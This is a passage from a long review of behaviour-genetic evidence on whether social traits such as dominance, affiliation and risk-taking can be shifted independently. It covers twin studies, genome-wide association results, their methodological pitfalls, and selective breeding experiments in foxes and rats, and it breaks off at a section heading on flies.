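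The study used raw ratings, so answering habits may also have affected the results. Some people give high ratings to almost everything, which pushes up the correlations between all the scales, even those for opposing values, and could hide a genetic conflict between power and benevolence. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, removed this effect by subtracting each person's average rating. In 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11 and their parents, they found that genes explained most of the similarity between parents and children. Most of the differences between children came from experiences that family members didn't share.

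*A behavior genetic study of the connection between social values and personality* (Schermer, Vernon and colleagues, 2011) measured motivations more directly. Volunteers ranked two lists of 18 values and completed a personality questionnaire with separate scales for affiliation, dominance, nurturance and harm avoidance, which is roughly the opposite of physical risk-taking. Prosocial values had a genetic correlation of 0.47 with nurturance and 0.29 with affiliation. Their correlations with dominance (−0.18) and harm avoidance (0.12) were weaker, and both intervals included zero. We would expect this pattern if genetic influences on caring for others had only small effects on dominance and caution.

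However, the genetic analyses used only about 93 identical and 50 fraternal pairs, and Schermer and colleagues advise readers to interpret the signs of the correlations but not their sizes. An earlier analysis of the same sample found no genetic influence on the dominance scale and attributed 38% of its variance to the shared environment. That is an odd result for a personality trait, and genetic and shared-environment effects are easy to confuse in a sample this small.

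Prosocial values correlated at 0.68 in identical twins and 0.06 in fraternal twins. Falconer's equations would put their heritability at 124%, which is impossible. The published figure is 63%, from a model that allows only additive genetic effects. The low correlation between fraternal twins may reflect non-additive genetic effects, or just chance in a small sample. Non-additive effects would matter for precision because selection acts mainly on additive ones, so the similarity of identical twins would be a poor guide to what selection could change.

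*Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviews twin studies of values, in which significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. But heritability alone doesn't show that the genome specifies any value.

Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, avoided the assumptions of twin studies by comparing a polygenic index for neuroticism with people's values. The associations formed a wave around Schwartz's circle, positive on one side and negative on the other. So the genetic influences on neuroticism were associated with a shift in the whole pattern of priorities. Such spillover is broad, but someone who knew the circle could predict much of it.

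### Trust and risk in games with real money

Economic games record what people do when money is at stake, rather than what they say about themselves in questionnaires. In the trust game, a player decides how much of a sum to hand to a stranger, who then decides how much to give back. According to *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms*, the economist David Cesarini and colleagues had twins in Sweden and the United States play this game. In Sweden, the amounts handed over correlated at 0.25 in identical pairs and 0.01 in fraternal pairs. In the United States, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.07. The estimated heritability was 20% in Sweden (interval 3–38%) and 10% in the United States (4–21%).

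Questionnaire studies of trust disagree far more. *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents* (Wootton, Davis and colleagues, 2016) surveyed more than 7,000 British twins and estimated heritability at 57% for trust in people generally and 51% for trust in friends. The Norwegian estimate was 25%. *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust* (Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma, 2014) found almost no genetic influence in a sample of about a thousand. Age, country and the wording of the questions probably contribute to these differences. A single decision in a game is also a noisy measure, which lowers its heritability. The genetic correlations between trust and other traits are therefore uncertain too.

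*Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* cites studies that found only very weak associations between general attitudes to risk and decisions in the trust game, in which players risk money by handing it to a stranger. This suggests that social and financial risk-taking are largely separate in behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about genes. If both measures had a heritability of 0.20, a genetic correlation of 0.50 would add only 0.10 to the correlation between them. Genome-wide studies, with their much larger samples, are better placed to detect overlap of that size.

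### From broad traits to single questions

Extraversion is the obvious place to look for a genetic split between dominance and affiliation, because its narrower traits, called facets, include both assertiveness and warmth. Røysamb, Nes and colleagues (2018), in *Genetics, personality and wellbeing*, gave a detailed personality questionnaire to 1,516 Norwegian twins. Life satisfaction had a correlation of 0.25 with assertiveness, 0.17 with warmth and only 0.05 with excitement-seeking, so the facets are not interchangeable. But the twin analyses covered only the four facets that best predicted life satisfaction, which were activity, positive emotions, anxiety and depression. They therefore give no genetic correlation between assertiveness and warmth.

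Other studies have looked below facets, at single questions, and found heritable differences even there. Henry, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Nuanced HEXACO*, analysed a questionnaire that measures six broad traits and 25 facets, using 4,098 twin pairs from Croatia, Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom. For each question, they used people's scores on all the facets to predict their answer, leaving that question out of its own facet score. They then tested whether the part of the answer that the facets couldn't predict was heritable.

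The median heritability was 0.30 for the original answers and 0.16 for the remainders. About 69% of the remainders were significantly heritable after correction for the number of tests. When Henry and colleagues adjusted for the unreliability of single questions, the medians rose to about 0.46 and 0.39. An earlier analysis of a different questionnaire, with 240 questions, found very similar unadjusted medians of 0.28 and 0.14. Personality researchers call these very narrow traits nuances. Examples include crying when other people cry and wanting to attend a classical concert.

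The median standard deviation was 0.82 points for the original answers and 0.63 for the remainders. Multiplying each variance by its heritability gives a rough estimate that 31% of the genetic variance in a typical answer remains after removing what the facets predict. With the same proportion of people selected, the answer would change about 41% as fast as under unrestricted selection. So even with 25 facets to protect, selection might still have substantial narrow variation to work with.

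The calculation assumes that a remainder with no correlation to the facets also has no genetic correlation to them, which may not be true. Henry and colleagues removed the ordinary correlation, which mixes genetic and environmental influences. If those influences act in different proportions, a genetic correlation can remain, cancelled out by an environmental one of the opposite sign. Selection on the remainder would then still change the facets.

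Researchers also dispute what the remainders measure. Critics, including the psychologist Jüri Allik, argue that a facet scale with only a few questions covers its trait incompletely, so some of the broad trait remains in each answer. Henry and colleagues reply that they removed all 25 facets, and that single questions often predict life outcomes better than facets do. This weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it, because random error in the facet scores would still leave some of the broad traits' influence in the remainders.

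Some of the heritable part may also reflect how people describe themselves, including how they understand a question or choose a point on the scale. People who knew the participants agreed with them only modestly about the remainders, with a median correlation of 0.10. One way to check is to have acquaintances rate the twins as well. *Sources of variance in personality facets* (2010) did this for 919 pairs to separate the facets from each rater's point of view.

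Even if nuances are real traits, their heritability doesn't show that any variant affects them specifically. Interest in classical concerts might depend on hearing, verbal ability, patience and the wish to fit in with educated friends. Variants with broad effects on each of these would make the interest heritable, and a personality questionnaire wouldn't measure all of them. Broad influences could also interact in ways that a sum of facets can't capture, for example if anxiety discouraged concert-going only in people who disliked crowds.

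Genetic correlations among the remainders, estimated from twin data, could help to distinguish these possibilities. If each nuance had its own genetic influences, the correlations should be close to zero. If a few unmeasured broad influences produced the remainders, they should form clusters, and a signal that shifted one nuance would shift the rest of its cluster too.

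## Read the genome-wide studies and check their genetic correlations

Twin studies infer genetic overlap from family resemblance, while genome-wide association studies (GWAS) look for the variants responsible. Early studies of single candidate genes, such as the serotonin transporter gene, produced mostly false positives. The first GWAS of the Big Five, which tested about 4,000 Italians in 2010, found no significant variants, according to a review by Schwaba and colleagues.

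The candidate genes fitted a theory from some psychologists that linked extraversion and openness to dopamine, and the other three traits to serotonin. If the theory were right, precision would be easier, because changing one neurotransmitter system would shift a known group of traits and leave the rest alone. Genome-wide results give it little support. *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study*, a 2025 preprint by Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues, tested whether associations with personality cluster in genes that are especially active in dopamine or serotonin neurons. Neither type of neuron ranked among the most enriched. *Genetic Predisposition and Infidelity* reports that a GWAS of risk tolerance and risky behaviour in more than a million people also found no excess of associations in the genes that earlier researchers had proposed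 for risk tolerance.

### Five traits and 1,260 variants

Nature published the final version of the preprint in September 2026 as *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality*. The study combined 46 cohorts, with between 611,037 and 1.14 million participants depending on the trait. It identified 1,260 lead variants (those with the strongest association in their part of the genome), 824 of them new. Neuroticism has 706 lead variants, extraversion 258 and agreeableness 39, according to Nature's *Peer Review File*.

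The preprint reported almost the same total, 1,257, and gives four details that bear on precision:

- 82% of the loci reached significance for only one of the five traits.
- The average genetic correlation between two traits, ignoring its sign, was 0.19.
- The traits had similar rankings of enriched gene sets, with an average rank correlation of 0.72.
- Each trait had on average about 16,180 effective variants, an estimate of how many common variants contribute independently.

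A gene set is a group of genes with something in common, such as high activity in one type of neuron. Researchers rank the sets by how strongly a trait's associations concentrate in them.

These results seem to conflict. The single-trait loci and low genetic correlation suggest that genes can shift one trait without much effect on the others, but the similar gene-set rankings suggest that all five traits depend on much the same cells. Each copy of the median lead variant for extraversion moves a person by just 0.009 standard deviations, roughly from the 50th percentile to the 50.35th.

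The low correlation partly reflects how psychologists built the Big Five. They sorted thousands of descriptive words into groups that tend to go together. Each of the five totals therefore combines traits that correlate with one another, and the totals correlate only weakly with each other. Schwaba and colleagues found that the genetic correlations are about as large as the ordinary ones. The average correlation of 0.19 between the totals therefore doesn't show that two social motivations picked at random would be as weakly correlated.

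A breeder who protected only the other four personality totals would also miss changes in traits outside the Big Five. Variants linked to higher extraversion were also linked to a lower risk of depression and anxiety but a higher risk of neurodevelopmental disorders such as ADHD. Those linked to higher conscientiousness were also linked to a lower risk of neurodevelopmental disorders but a higher risk of compulsive ones.

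The biggest gap is in the evidence on dominance. The study used total extraversion scores, so it can't separate the wish for rank from the wish for company. The twin studies gave only indirect evidence on this.

Common variants also account for only part of the heritable differences. In their replies to the referees for Nature, Schwaba and colleagues cite two 2025 analyses based on how much DNA siblings happen to share, which varies from about 40% to 60%. The heritability estimates were 44% for risk-taking and 48% for a single question about talking versus listening. Common variants explain 9.3% of the variance in extraversion. A genetic correlation from a GWAS describes the overlap among common variants, and the overlap among rare variants could be different.

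### Risk-taking and externalizing behaviour

Two studies from 2018 used the UK Biobank question about whether people take risks. Clifton, Perry and colleagues, in *Genome–wide association study for risk taking propensity indicates shared pathways*, analysed 436,236 people and found 26 loci. *Genetics of self-reported risk-taking behaviour, trans-ethnic consistency* compared 83,677 risk-takers with 244,662 other people and found 10 loci. It also found strong positive genetic correlations with ADHD, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. A signal that made people more willing to take risks would therefore tend to raise their chances of developing each of these disorders.

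A later GWAS combined risk tolerance with other traits involving weak self-control, which psychologists call externalizing behaviour. *Genes regulating levels of ω‐3 long‐chain polyunsaturated fatty acids* lists its seven inputs: ADHD, problem drinking, cannabis use, smoking, age at first sex, number of sexual partners and general risk tolerance. With an effective sample of about 1.5 million people, the study found 579 lead variants. Schwaba and colleagues report that 93% of them lie in regions that earlier studies had associated with some other trait. In a separate American sample, people with a higher polygenic index for externalizing were more likely to have been arrested, used illicit drugs or lost a job.

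This can't be compared directly with the apparently opposite finding that 82% of personality loci affect a single trait, because the two percentages use different criteria for sharing. The personality figure counts a locus as shared only if it also reached significance for one of four other traits, while the externalizing figure counts a region as shared if it had appeared in a GWAS of anything. The externalizing study also looked for what its seven inputs have in common, which favours variants with broad effects.

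Variants around the gene *CADM2*, for example, are associated with traits as varied as risk-taking, adventurousness, ADHD symptoms and problematic use of alcohol and tobacco. Another gene, *FOXP2*, is associated with every Big Five trait except openness. Both genes help connections between neurons change, especially in the frontal cortex and striatum. Schwaba and colleagues suggest that they may affect how people learn from rewards, which would make them examples of a shared pathway.

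### Sociability and isolation

Bralten, Mota and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic underpinnings of sociability in the general population*, gave 342,461 people in UK Biobank a score from 0 to 4 based on four questions. Two were about behaviour (how often they saw friends or family, and which social venues they visited). The other two asked whether they worried after an embarrassing moment and whether they felt lonely. Common variants explained 6% of the variance in scores, and 18 loci reached significance. One of them is close to *DRD2*, which encodes a dopamine receptor, so dopamine genes may still have a role even though the dopamine theory failed.

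The sociability score had a genetic correlation of −0.67 with depression and −0.27 with autism. Removing people with psychiatric and neurological diagnoses from the GWAS hardly changed which variants were associated with sociability. But the score is partly based on questions about loneliness and worry, which are also common features of depression, so part of the −0.67 may come from this overlap.

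*Polygenic risk of social isolation behavior and its influence on psychopathology* (Socrates, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by measuring only what people did. The researchers combined four measures of isolated behaviour in up to 449,609 people. They then adjusted each variant's association with isolation by subtracting the part predicted by its associations with depression, autism and schizophrenia. That left 17 loci and a heritability of 4%.

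The signs in this table should be opposite, because one column measures sociability and the other isolation:

| Genetic correlation with | Sociability score | Isolated behaviour, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | −0.67 | 0.09 |
| Autism | −0.27 | 0.23 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| Loneliness | −0.45 | 0.29 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The genetic correlation with depression drops from 0.67 to 0.09 in the second study, while the correlation with autism stays about as strong. The second study both changed the measure and adjusted for depression, which may have removed some real overlap, so the drop doesn't show that the wish for company is genetically almost independent of depression. The autism result is more informative because it held despite both changes. A signal that made people spend more time alone would probably also shift some autistic traits.

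A polygenic index from the isolation study predicted the friendships of British adolescents at 18 but not at 12, and explained only 0.6% of the differences between them. Socrates and colleagues suggest that parents largely choose young children's company, so the children's own tendencies show less. One of the isolation study's loci lies in *CADM2*, a region also associated with risk-taking.

### A significance threshold can make shared loci look specific

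A variant can affect two traits but reach the significance threshold for only one of them. Readers can calculate the size of this problem from the published effect sizes.

If a variant has two equally common versions and shifts a trait by 0.009 standard deviations per copy, the median for extraversion, its expected test statistic in a GWAS of *N* people is about 0.009 × √(*N*/2). With 612,000 people, this is 4.98, below the usual significance threshold of 5.45, but chance fluctuations would still make the variant reach significance about 32% of the time. If the variant had half that effect on a second trait, it would reach significance for that trait in only about one in 650 studies of this size.

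If every variant affected two traits equally, and each study had this 32% chance of detecting it, about 10% of the variants would reach significance for both traits and 44% for exactly one. Of the variants that reached significance at all, 81% would appear to affect only one trait, even though all of them affected two.

This is almost the same as the 82% in the real data. The match is partly luck, because real variants differ in frequency and effect size, but it shows that the 82% isn't evidence that variants are specific. Unequal sample sizes add to the problem, because the same variant would have about a 91% chance of reaching significance in the neuroticism GWAS, which had 1.14 million participants, and a 32% chance in the agreeableness GWAS.

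Unlike the 82% figure, the average genetic correlation of 0.19 doesn't have this weakness, because researchers estimate it from all the measured variants, whether or not they reach significance.

### Neighbouring variants can make separate effects look shared

The opposite error is to mistake two neighbouring variants, one affecting each trait, for a single shared locus. The 93% figure for externalizing could include such errors because it compares whole regions. The GWAS literature covers thousands of traits, so many regions will have a past association with something, whether or not the same variant is responsible.

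A match at a single variant is better evidence. In their review, Schwaba and colleagues describe a variant in the gene *NEGR1* that is associated with both externalizing behaviour and how quickly the heart recovers after exercise. Even then, a nearby variant that wasn't measured might be the cause of one of the two associations.

A referee for Nature raised a related concern about the count of personality variants. Schwaba and colleagues had counted associations more than 250,000 DNA letters apart as separate, but in some stretches of the genome people inherit much longer segments as a block. They rechecked every lead variant against all the others on its chromosome, and 1,239 of the 1,260 remained independent.

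Neighbouring variants are unlikely to explain a genetic correlation across the whole genome, because the versions that raise one trait would have to sit next to the versions that raise the other far more often than expected by chance, in thousands of places. So this check weakens claims about particular loci, including the 93%, but barely weakens claims based on the correlations.

The distinction matters less to a breeder than to a biologist. If two variants are so close together that they are rarely inherited separately, selection moves them together for many generations, much as if they were one variant with two effects. Knowing that there are two variants would help only someone who could change a single letter of DNA.

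### Mating across traits can create a correlation

Genetic correlations can also arise from how people choose partners. *The Genetic Correlation between Height and IQ* found that people with higher IQs tended to have taller partners, with a correlation of 0.18 or 0.11 depending on which partner's IQ was compared with the other's height. The children of such couples inherit variants for height from one parent and for IQ from the other. The two traits then become genetically correlated in the population even if no variant affects both.

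To see how large the effect can get, suppose that no variant affects both X and Y, but one partner's breeding value for X correlates at *m* with the other's for Y. A child receives half of each parent's breeding value on average, so X and Y have a genetic correlation of *m*/2 in the children. It rises to 3*m*/4 in the grandchildren and approaches *m* if couples keep pairing up in the same way. Mating alone could therefore produce a genetic correlation of 0.19 only if *m* were about 0.19.

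A correlation that large seems unlikely for the Big Five. Schwaba and colleagues estimated the genetic correlation between partners for each trait at between 0.01 and 0.04, compared with 0.37 for educational attainment. After a referee for Nature pointed out flaws in how they had identified couples in UK Biobank, they repeated the analysis with 78,236 pairs, and the combined estimates stayed the same to two decimal places. These estimates compare partners on the same trait, while the model depends on correlations across different traits, but those would have to be several times larger than any of these Big Five estimates to explain the average of 0.19.

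Genetic correlations between psychiatric traits are more exposed to bias from non-random mating. In *Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health*, partners were about as similar across different mental health conditions (median correlation 0.14) as within the same one (0.13). *The genetic basis of major depressive disorder* argues that mating across traits can account for many of the reported genetic correlations between depression and other psychiatric disorders. It also describes a test for non-random mating, which checks whether the risk variants on a person's odd-numbered chromosomes predict those on the even-numbered ones, as they wouldn't if mating were random.

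The genetic correlation of −0.67 between sociability and depression is too large for assortative mating to be the main explanation. Assortative mating could explain much of the smaller correlations, such as the −0.15 between sociability and schizophrenia.

### Volunteers can distort a correlation

The people who take part in genetic studies can distort the results in a similar way. Conscientiousness and openness have a genetic correlation of −0.20, although people's scores on the two traits have a correlation of 0.08. In their replies to Nature, Schwaba and colleagues suggest that differences in who volunteers may be one reason. Educated people tend to score higher on both traits and are more likely to join a study. Among educated people, those who are less conscientious will tend to be more open, because something else must have helped them through school. This would create a negative correlation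 that doesn't exist in the wider population.

They also offer a different explanation, in which schooling raises both traits while genetic influences push them in opposite directions. The data don't show which explanation is right. But there is direct evidence that personality affects participation. The preprint found that variants associated with openness and agreeableness were also associated with completing UK Biobank's optional questionnaires, and variants associated with neuroticism were associated with skipping them. Since the average genetic correlation is only 0.19, this kind of bias could considerably change the estimate for a given pair of traits.

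### Family background confounds some traits more than others

A variant can also appear to influence a trait because of the family or region its carriers grew up in. Comparing siblings removes most of this bias and greatly reduces the bias from mating patterns.

Schwaba and colleagues applied this check in several ways. They first tested whether differences in polygenic indices between fraternal twins predicted differences in personality. The average effect was 0.158 standard deviations within twin pairs and 0.165 in the general population, so the effect within pairs was 96% as large. They cite other research in which the corresponding figures were about 60% for educational attainment, 80% for cognitive ability and 75% for externalizing problems.

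They then ran a GWAS within families, with up to 50,725 participants. Its results had an average genetic correlation of 0.86 with those of the population GWAS. The correlation was clearly below 1 for two traits, neuroticism (0.75) and agreeableness (0.79).

In the most relevant test of genetic correlations, Schwaba and colleagues estimated the correlations between the Big Five and 86 other traits and outcomes twice, once from the population data and once from the within-family personality data. The two sets of estimates agreed well (their correlation was 0.83), and neither was consistently larger. This suggests that family background does not systematically inflate the genetic correlations of personality. However, a referee for Nature noted that the within-family results rule out large confounding more firmly than small confounding, and the published version's conclusions are more cautious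 as a result.

Correlations that involve depression or externalizing behaviour don't pass this check so easily. In other research that the preprint cites, the common-variant heritability of depression fell by at least half when estimated within families. The genetic correlation of −0.67 between sociability and depression comes from population data, so it may partly reflect families whose members are both isolated and depressed for reasons other than the variants they inherit.

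### The same trait can have different genetics elsewhere

Genetic effects on a trait also vary between groups of people. In the published study, the genetic correlation between two cohorts for the same trait averaged between 0.67 and 0.73 for four of the Big Five, but only 0.45 for agreeableness. Part of this variation comes from differences between questionnaires, but age matters too. The genetic correlation between neuroticism in the youngest and oldest groups was 0.33, which a referee for Nature called striking. The estimate is uncertain, but clearly below 1.

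A variant that makes young people anxious might have much less effect on anxiety in older people, and its effect on sociability might also change with age. A breeder who relied on genetic correlations from one population could therefore misjudge the side effects of selection in another.

### Does one trait cause the other?

Mendelian randomization uses genetic variants to test whether a correlation comes from mediated pleiotropy. If trait X causes trait Y, every variant that affects X should also affect Y in the same proportion. For example, if sociability leads people to drink, a variant with twice the effect on sociability should have twice the effect on drinking. If variants instead affect both traits directly, the ratio can differ from one variant to the next.

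Clifton and colleagues used the method on risk-taking and body mass index. They estimated that risk-taking raises body mass index by about 0.25 standard deviations, but the ratio varied from variant to variant. They concluded that the traits share several pathways. So mediation may explain part of the overlap, but a change of circumstances that stopped risk-takers from gaining weight would probably not remove all of it.

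Schwaba and colleagues tested the Big Five against 13 outcomes. They required three versions of the method, with different assumptions about the variants that break the rule, to agree on the direction of the effect. Thirty-three links passed. In 24 of them, personality seemed to affect the outcome, with extraversion raising the risk of COVID infection, for instance, and conscientiousness making people less likely to start smoking. In the other nine, outcomes such as education, body weight and smoking seemed to affect personality. As a check, they tested three outcomes that a person's own personality can't cause, and found no links: birth weight, number of brothers and number of sisters. They didn't adjust the confidence intervals for the number of tests, so a few of the 33 may still be false.

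So some of the broad spillover from personality variants to health and habits is probably mediated, and a change of circumstances might weaken it.

The isolation study by Socrates and colleagues found no evidence that isolation causes depression or autism, or the reverse. But its estimate of the effect of isolation on depression was −70.9, with a standard error of 52.9, which is too imprecise to rule out any plausible effect. They had chosen a version of the method that allows for direct effects on both traits, which greatly reduces statistical power. It remains unclear whether the overlap between isolation and these disorders comes from shared pathways or from one leading to the other.

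None of these tests addressed whether dominance, affiliation and risk-taking cause one another. A genetic correlation between any two of them could be mediated, for example if people who enjoy company face more situations where they have to take social risks.

### How traits can share most of their variants with little correlation

The remaining puzzle is why the Big Five have low genetic correlations but similar gene-set rankings. A genetic correlation mixes two quantities: how many variants the traits share, and how well the shared variants agree in direction and size. If shared and unshared variants have effects of similar size, then:

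*r* = *ρ* × *n*(shared) / √(*n*X × *n*Y)

Here *n*X and *n*Y are the numbers of variants that affect each trait, *n*(shared) is the number that affect both, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two effects among the shared variants.

Suppose 16,000 variants, close to the estimate for the Big Five, affect each of two traits. A genetic correlation of 0.19 could arise if the traits shared only 3,040 variants and each of these affected both traits in the same way. It could also arise if the traits shared all 16,000 but the variants' effects on one trait had a correlation of 0.19 with their effects on the other, so that most of the side effects cancelled.

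A statistical method called MiXeR is designed to tell these situations apart. It treats the genome as a mixture of variants that affect neither trait, only one, or both, and finds the mixture that best fits the GWAS results. If the traits share few variants, most variants with a strong effect on X will have no effect on Y. If they share nearly all of them, variants with a strong effect on X will also tend to affect Y, but some will raise it and others will lower it, a pattern that an ordinary genetic correlation misses.

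*Polygenic overlap of substance use behaviors and disorders* applied MiXeR to tobacco, alcohol and cannabis use and reported overlap with externalizing and internalizing problems, independent of the genetic correlations. So for traits closely related to risk-taking, a low genetic correlation isn't good evidence that the traits involve different variants.

The gene-set rankings of the Big Five are also consistent with extensive sharing, since enrichment ignores the direction of a variant's effect. But they don't prove it, because two traits can be associated with the same gene set through different genes, or through different variants of the same gene. Many of the top sets also contain genes that are active in neurons and rarely tolerate damage. These sets are also enriched for psychiatric disorders and cognitive ability, so a rank correlation of 0.72 may show little more than that all five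 traits depend on the brain.

The genetic correlation is 0.19 whether the traits share 3,040 variants or 16,000, so the number makes no difference to selection across the whole genome, but it does matter for an intervention on a single variant. If the traits shared 3,040 variants, about four fifths of the variants for one trait would leave the other unchanged, whereas if they shared all 16,000, nearly every variant would affect both.

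## Breed animals for one behaviour and see what else changes

Genetic correlations from human studies predict how other traits would change if selection changed one trait. In other animals, researchers can carry out the selection and observe the results. They score a single behaviour, breed the highest scorers and repeat this for many generations, while every other trait is free to change. The score is a coarse signal because it determines which animals breed but doesn't specify how their brains should produce the behaviour. Selective breeding is therefore the most direct test of precision, but traits in a small population also change without selection.

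### What a sound experiment needs

Suppose 20 males and 20 females breed in each generation. Each parent passes on a random half of its variants, so some variants become more common by luck, a process called genetic drift. For an unselected trait with a heritability of 0.40, drift would typically move the line's average by about 0.42 standard deviations over 20 generations, up or down. Two lines that started identical would typically end up 0.60 standard deviations apart. If selection raised the target trait by three standard deviations, a genetic correlation of 0.19 between the two traits would produce a gap of about the same size, so researchers can't tell the two causes apart from a single selected line.

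Small populations also become inbred. When relatives mate, their offspring are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful variant, which can reduce fertility and vigour. A researcher who compared an inbred selected line with wild animals might mistake this damage for a side effect of selecting for the behaviour.

A sound experiment therefore starts from one population and splits it at random into selected lines and unselected control lines of equal size. The control lines go through similar inbreeding, and several lines of each kind show how far drift alone can move a trait. Experiments commonly use only two of each. If a trait drifts at random in all four, there is a one in three chance that both selected lines end up above both control lines or both end up below them. With three of each the chance is one in ten, and with four it is one in 35.

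Researchers must also measure the traits they didn't select, preferably without knowing which line an animal comes from.

### The farm foxes

In 1959, the Russian geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the best-known selection experiment on behaviour, to test whether selecting for tameness alone would produce the other traits of domestic animals. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) reports that he started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from Soviet fur farms and bred those that reacted least fearfully when someone put a hand into the cage. Lyudmila Trut later led the experiment, which has run for more than 60 years.

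Selection was strong. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that about 5% of males and 20% of females bred in each generation. For a normally distributed trait, this gives an average selection intensity of 1.73, almost the same as breeding from the top tenth of both sexes.

Most of the original foxes met human contact with fear or aggression. Within about ten generations, the selected foxes sought human attention. Their stress system changed too: *Being a Dog* describes much lower cortisol in the blood and a weaker response from the adrenal glands, which release that hormone. Changes in appearance were less common, as these frequencies collected by Lord and colleagues show:

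| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White spotting | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Floppy ears were almost as rare in the selected foxes as in the others, though popular accounts often feature them. White spots and curled tails became much more common, but only 12% of the selected foxes had white spots and 9% had curled tails. The selected foxes also matured about a month earlier, and 16% had a longer breeding season.

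Another limitation of the experiment is that its score combined affiliation with fearlessness. The breeders favoured foxes that whined and wagged their tails at people as well as foxes that showed little fear. *Combined change of behavioral traits for domestication and gene‐networks in mice*, a later study, distinguishes active tameness, the motivation to approach people, from passive tameness, the reluctance to avoid them. Laboratory strains differed from wild strains in passive tameness but not in active tameness. Generations of laboratory breeding may therefore have made the mice less likely to avoid people without making them more motivated to approach, though the strains' separate histories could also have contributed to the difference.

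### Does selection for tameness cause a domestication syndrome?

Belyaev thought that selection on behaviour had altered the regulation of several connected systems. Many biologists took the fox experiment as proof of a domestication syndrome, a set of traits that appears across domestic species as a by-product of selection for tameness. *The domestication of the larynx* defends this view, citing a similar experiment on wild-caught rats and changes that appeared in the foxes within six generations without being selected for.

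A popular explanation involves the neural crest, embryonic cells that develop into pigment cells, parts of the face and the inner part of the adrenal glands. If genetic variants that reduced the supply of these cells also made animals calmer, selection for tameness would tend to produce white patches and shorter snouts. This would be pleiotropy through a shared pathway, and breeders would find it hard to select for calmness without the other changes.

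Lord and colleagues object that many of the traits are older than the experiment. Fox farming began on Prince Edward Island in Canada in the 1880s, and in 1928 a Canadian promoter supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian industry. Researchers tested mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to offspring, from 24 of the experimental foxes and traced all of them to Canadian ancestors. The island's farmers had deliberately bred for white markings, and some of their foxes already had floppy ears or were friendly towards people.

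This refutes the story that Belyaev turned wild foxes into something like dogs in ten generations. It doesn't rule out spillover, because selection mostly works on variants that are already present. If white spotting rose from 1% of foxes to 12% under selection for tameness, that rise would still need an explanation.

The stronger objections concern the experiment's design. Belyaev bred only one tame line, and its ancestors had passed through at least three episodes in which a few animals founded a new population, so drift could explain even large differences from the unselected foxes. The breeders brought in foxes from other Siberian farms to limit drift and inbreeding, but without a second tame line nobody can measure how much drift remained. They could also see each fox's coat while they scored its behaviour, so they may have unconsciously favoured foxes with unusual coats.

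Lord and colleagues require a syndrome trait to appear or spread when selection begins, to be more common in the selected population, and to occur more often in that population's tamer individuals. None of the foxes' traits met all three criteria. But for most of them, there were no published data on whether tamer individuals had the trait more often, so an association has not been ruled out.

Other researchers thought the standard was too strict. Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepted some of the points about the foxes' origins but argued that the criteria exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, also argued that the evaluation was inadequate. Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied to Wright in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, questioning the comparisons behind those shared features.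 Studies of brain size in horses, for example, used Przewalski's horse as the wild animal, although it descends from early domestic horses. Lord and colleagues also noted that researchers have rarely established how much two equally separated populations would differ without domestication.

Part of this dispute is about what to call a syndrome. A list of features that domestic animals share isn't enough to answer the question of precision, because they could share them for reasons other than tameness. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes one such reason in its title. The third criterion of Lord and colleagues is more useful, because it tests whether two traits go together within one population. This test doesn't support the syndrome in dogs, because *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* found that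 pigmentation didn't predict cortisol levels.

The tame foxes' earlier breeding looks like a real consequence of their tameness. Stress suppresses reproduction in captivity, and the unselected foxes had higher levels of stress hormones. In an early study from the experiment, less fearful foxes bred earlier, and a fox that became more fearful with age no longer bred early. This suggests mediated pleiotropy, in which the variants reduce fear and the reduced fear changes breeding. Better conditions for fearful foxes might then shrink the difference in breeding time without any change in their genes.

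### Crossing tame and aggressive rats

Researchers can test for shared genes more directly by crossing two selected lines. The first generation of offspring inherits one set of chromosomes from each line. When these animals mate with each other, their offspring receive new mixtures, so variants that accumulated in the same line by chance can separate. If tameness and white spots depend on the same variants, the white-spotted grandchildren should still tend to be tamer than the others.

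Albert, Carlborg and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic architecture of tameness in a rat model of animal domestication*, crossed two lines of rats that breeders had selected for more than 60 generations, one for tameness towards people and the other for aggression. They measured 45 traits in more than 700 animals from the cross and found two regions of the genome with significant effects on tameness. These overlapped with regions that affected adrenal gland weight and anxiety-related behaviour. A different region influenced white spots on the coat but had no significant effect on tameness.

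So the change in the adrenal glands probably came with tameness, but white fur didn't share tameness's main genetic influence. The neural crest hypothesis predicts that both should be linked to tameness, so the result counts against it, at least in these rats. *The taming of the neural crest* (2016) looked at domestic animals in general and similarly found no compelling genomic evidence that any part of the syndrome was a by-product of selection for tameness.

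The overlap with adrenal weight still has several possible explanations. One variant might affect both the brain and the glands, or frequent fear might enlarge the glands. There might also be two neighbouring variants, one affecting fear and the other the glands. Chromosomes exchange only a few large pieces in each generation, so a region found in such a cross can contain hundreds of genes.

The cross could also have missed small shared effects. A follow-up, *Genetic influences on brain gene expression in rats*, suggested that 60 generations of selection had shifted the frequencies of many of the relevant variants without eliminating the alternatives from the lines. A simple comparison of the two lines' chromosomes has little power to detect such variants.

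### Flies bred to fight

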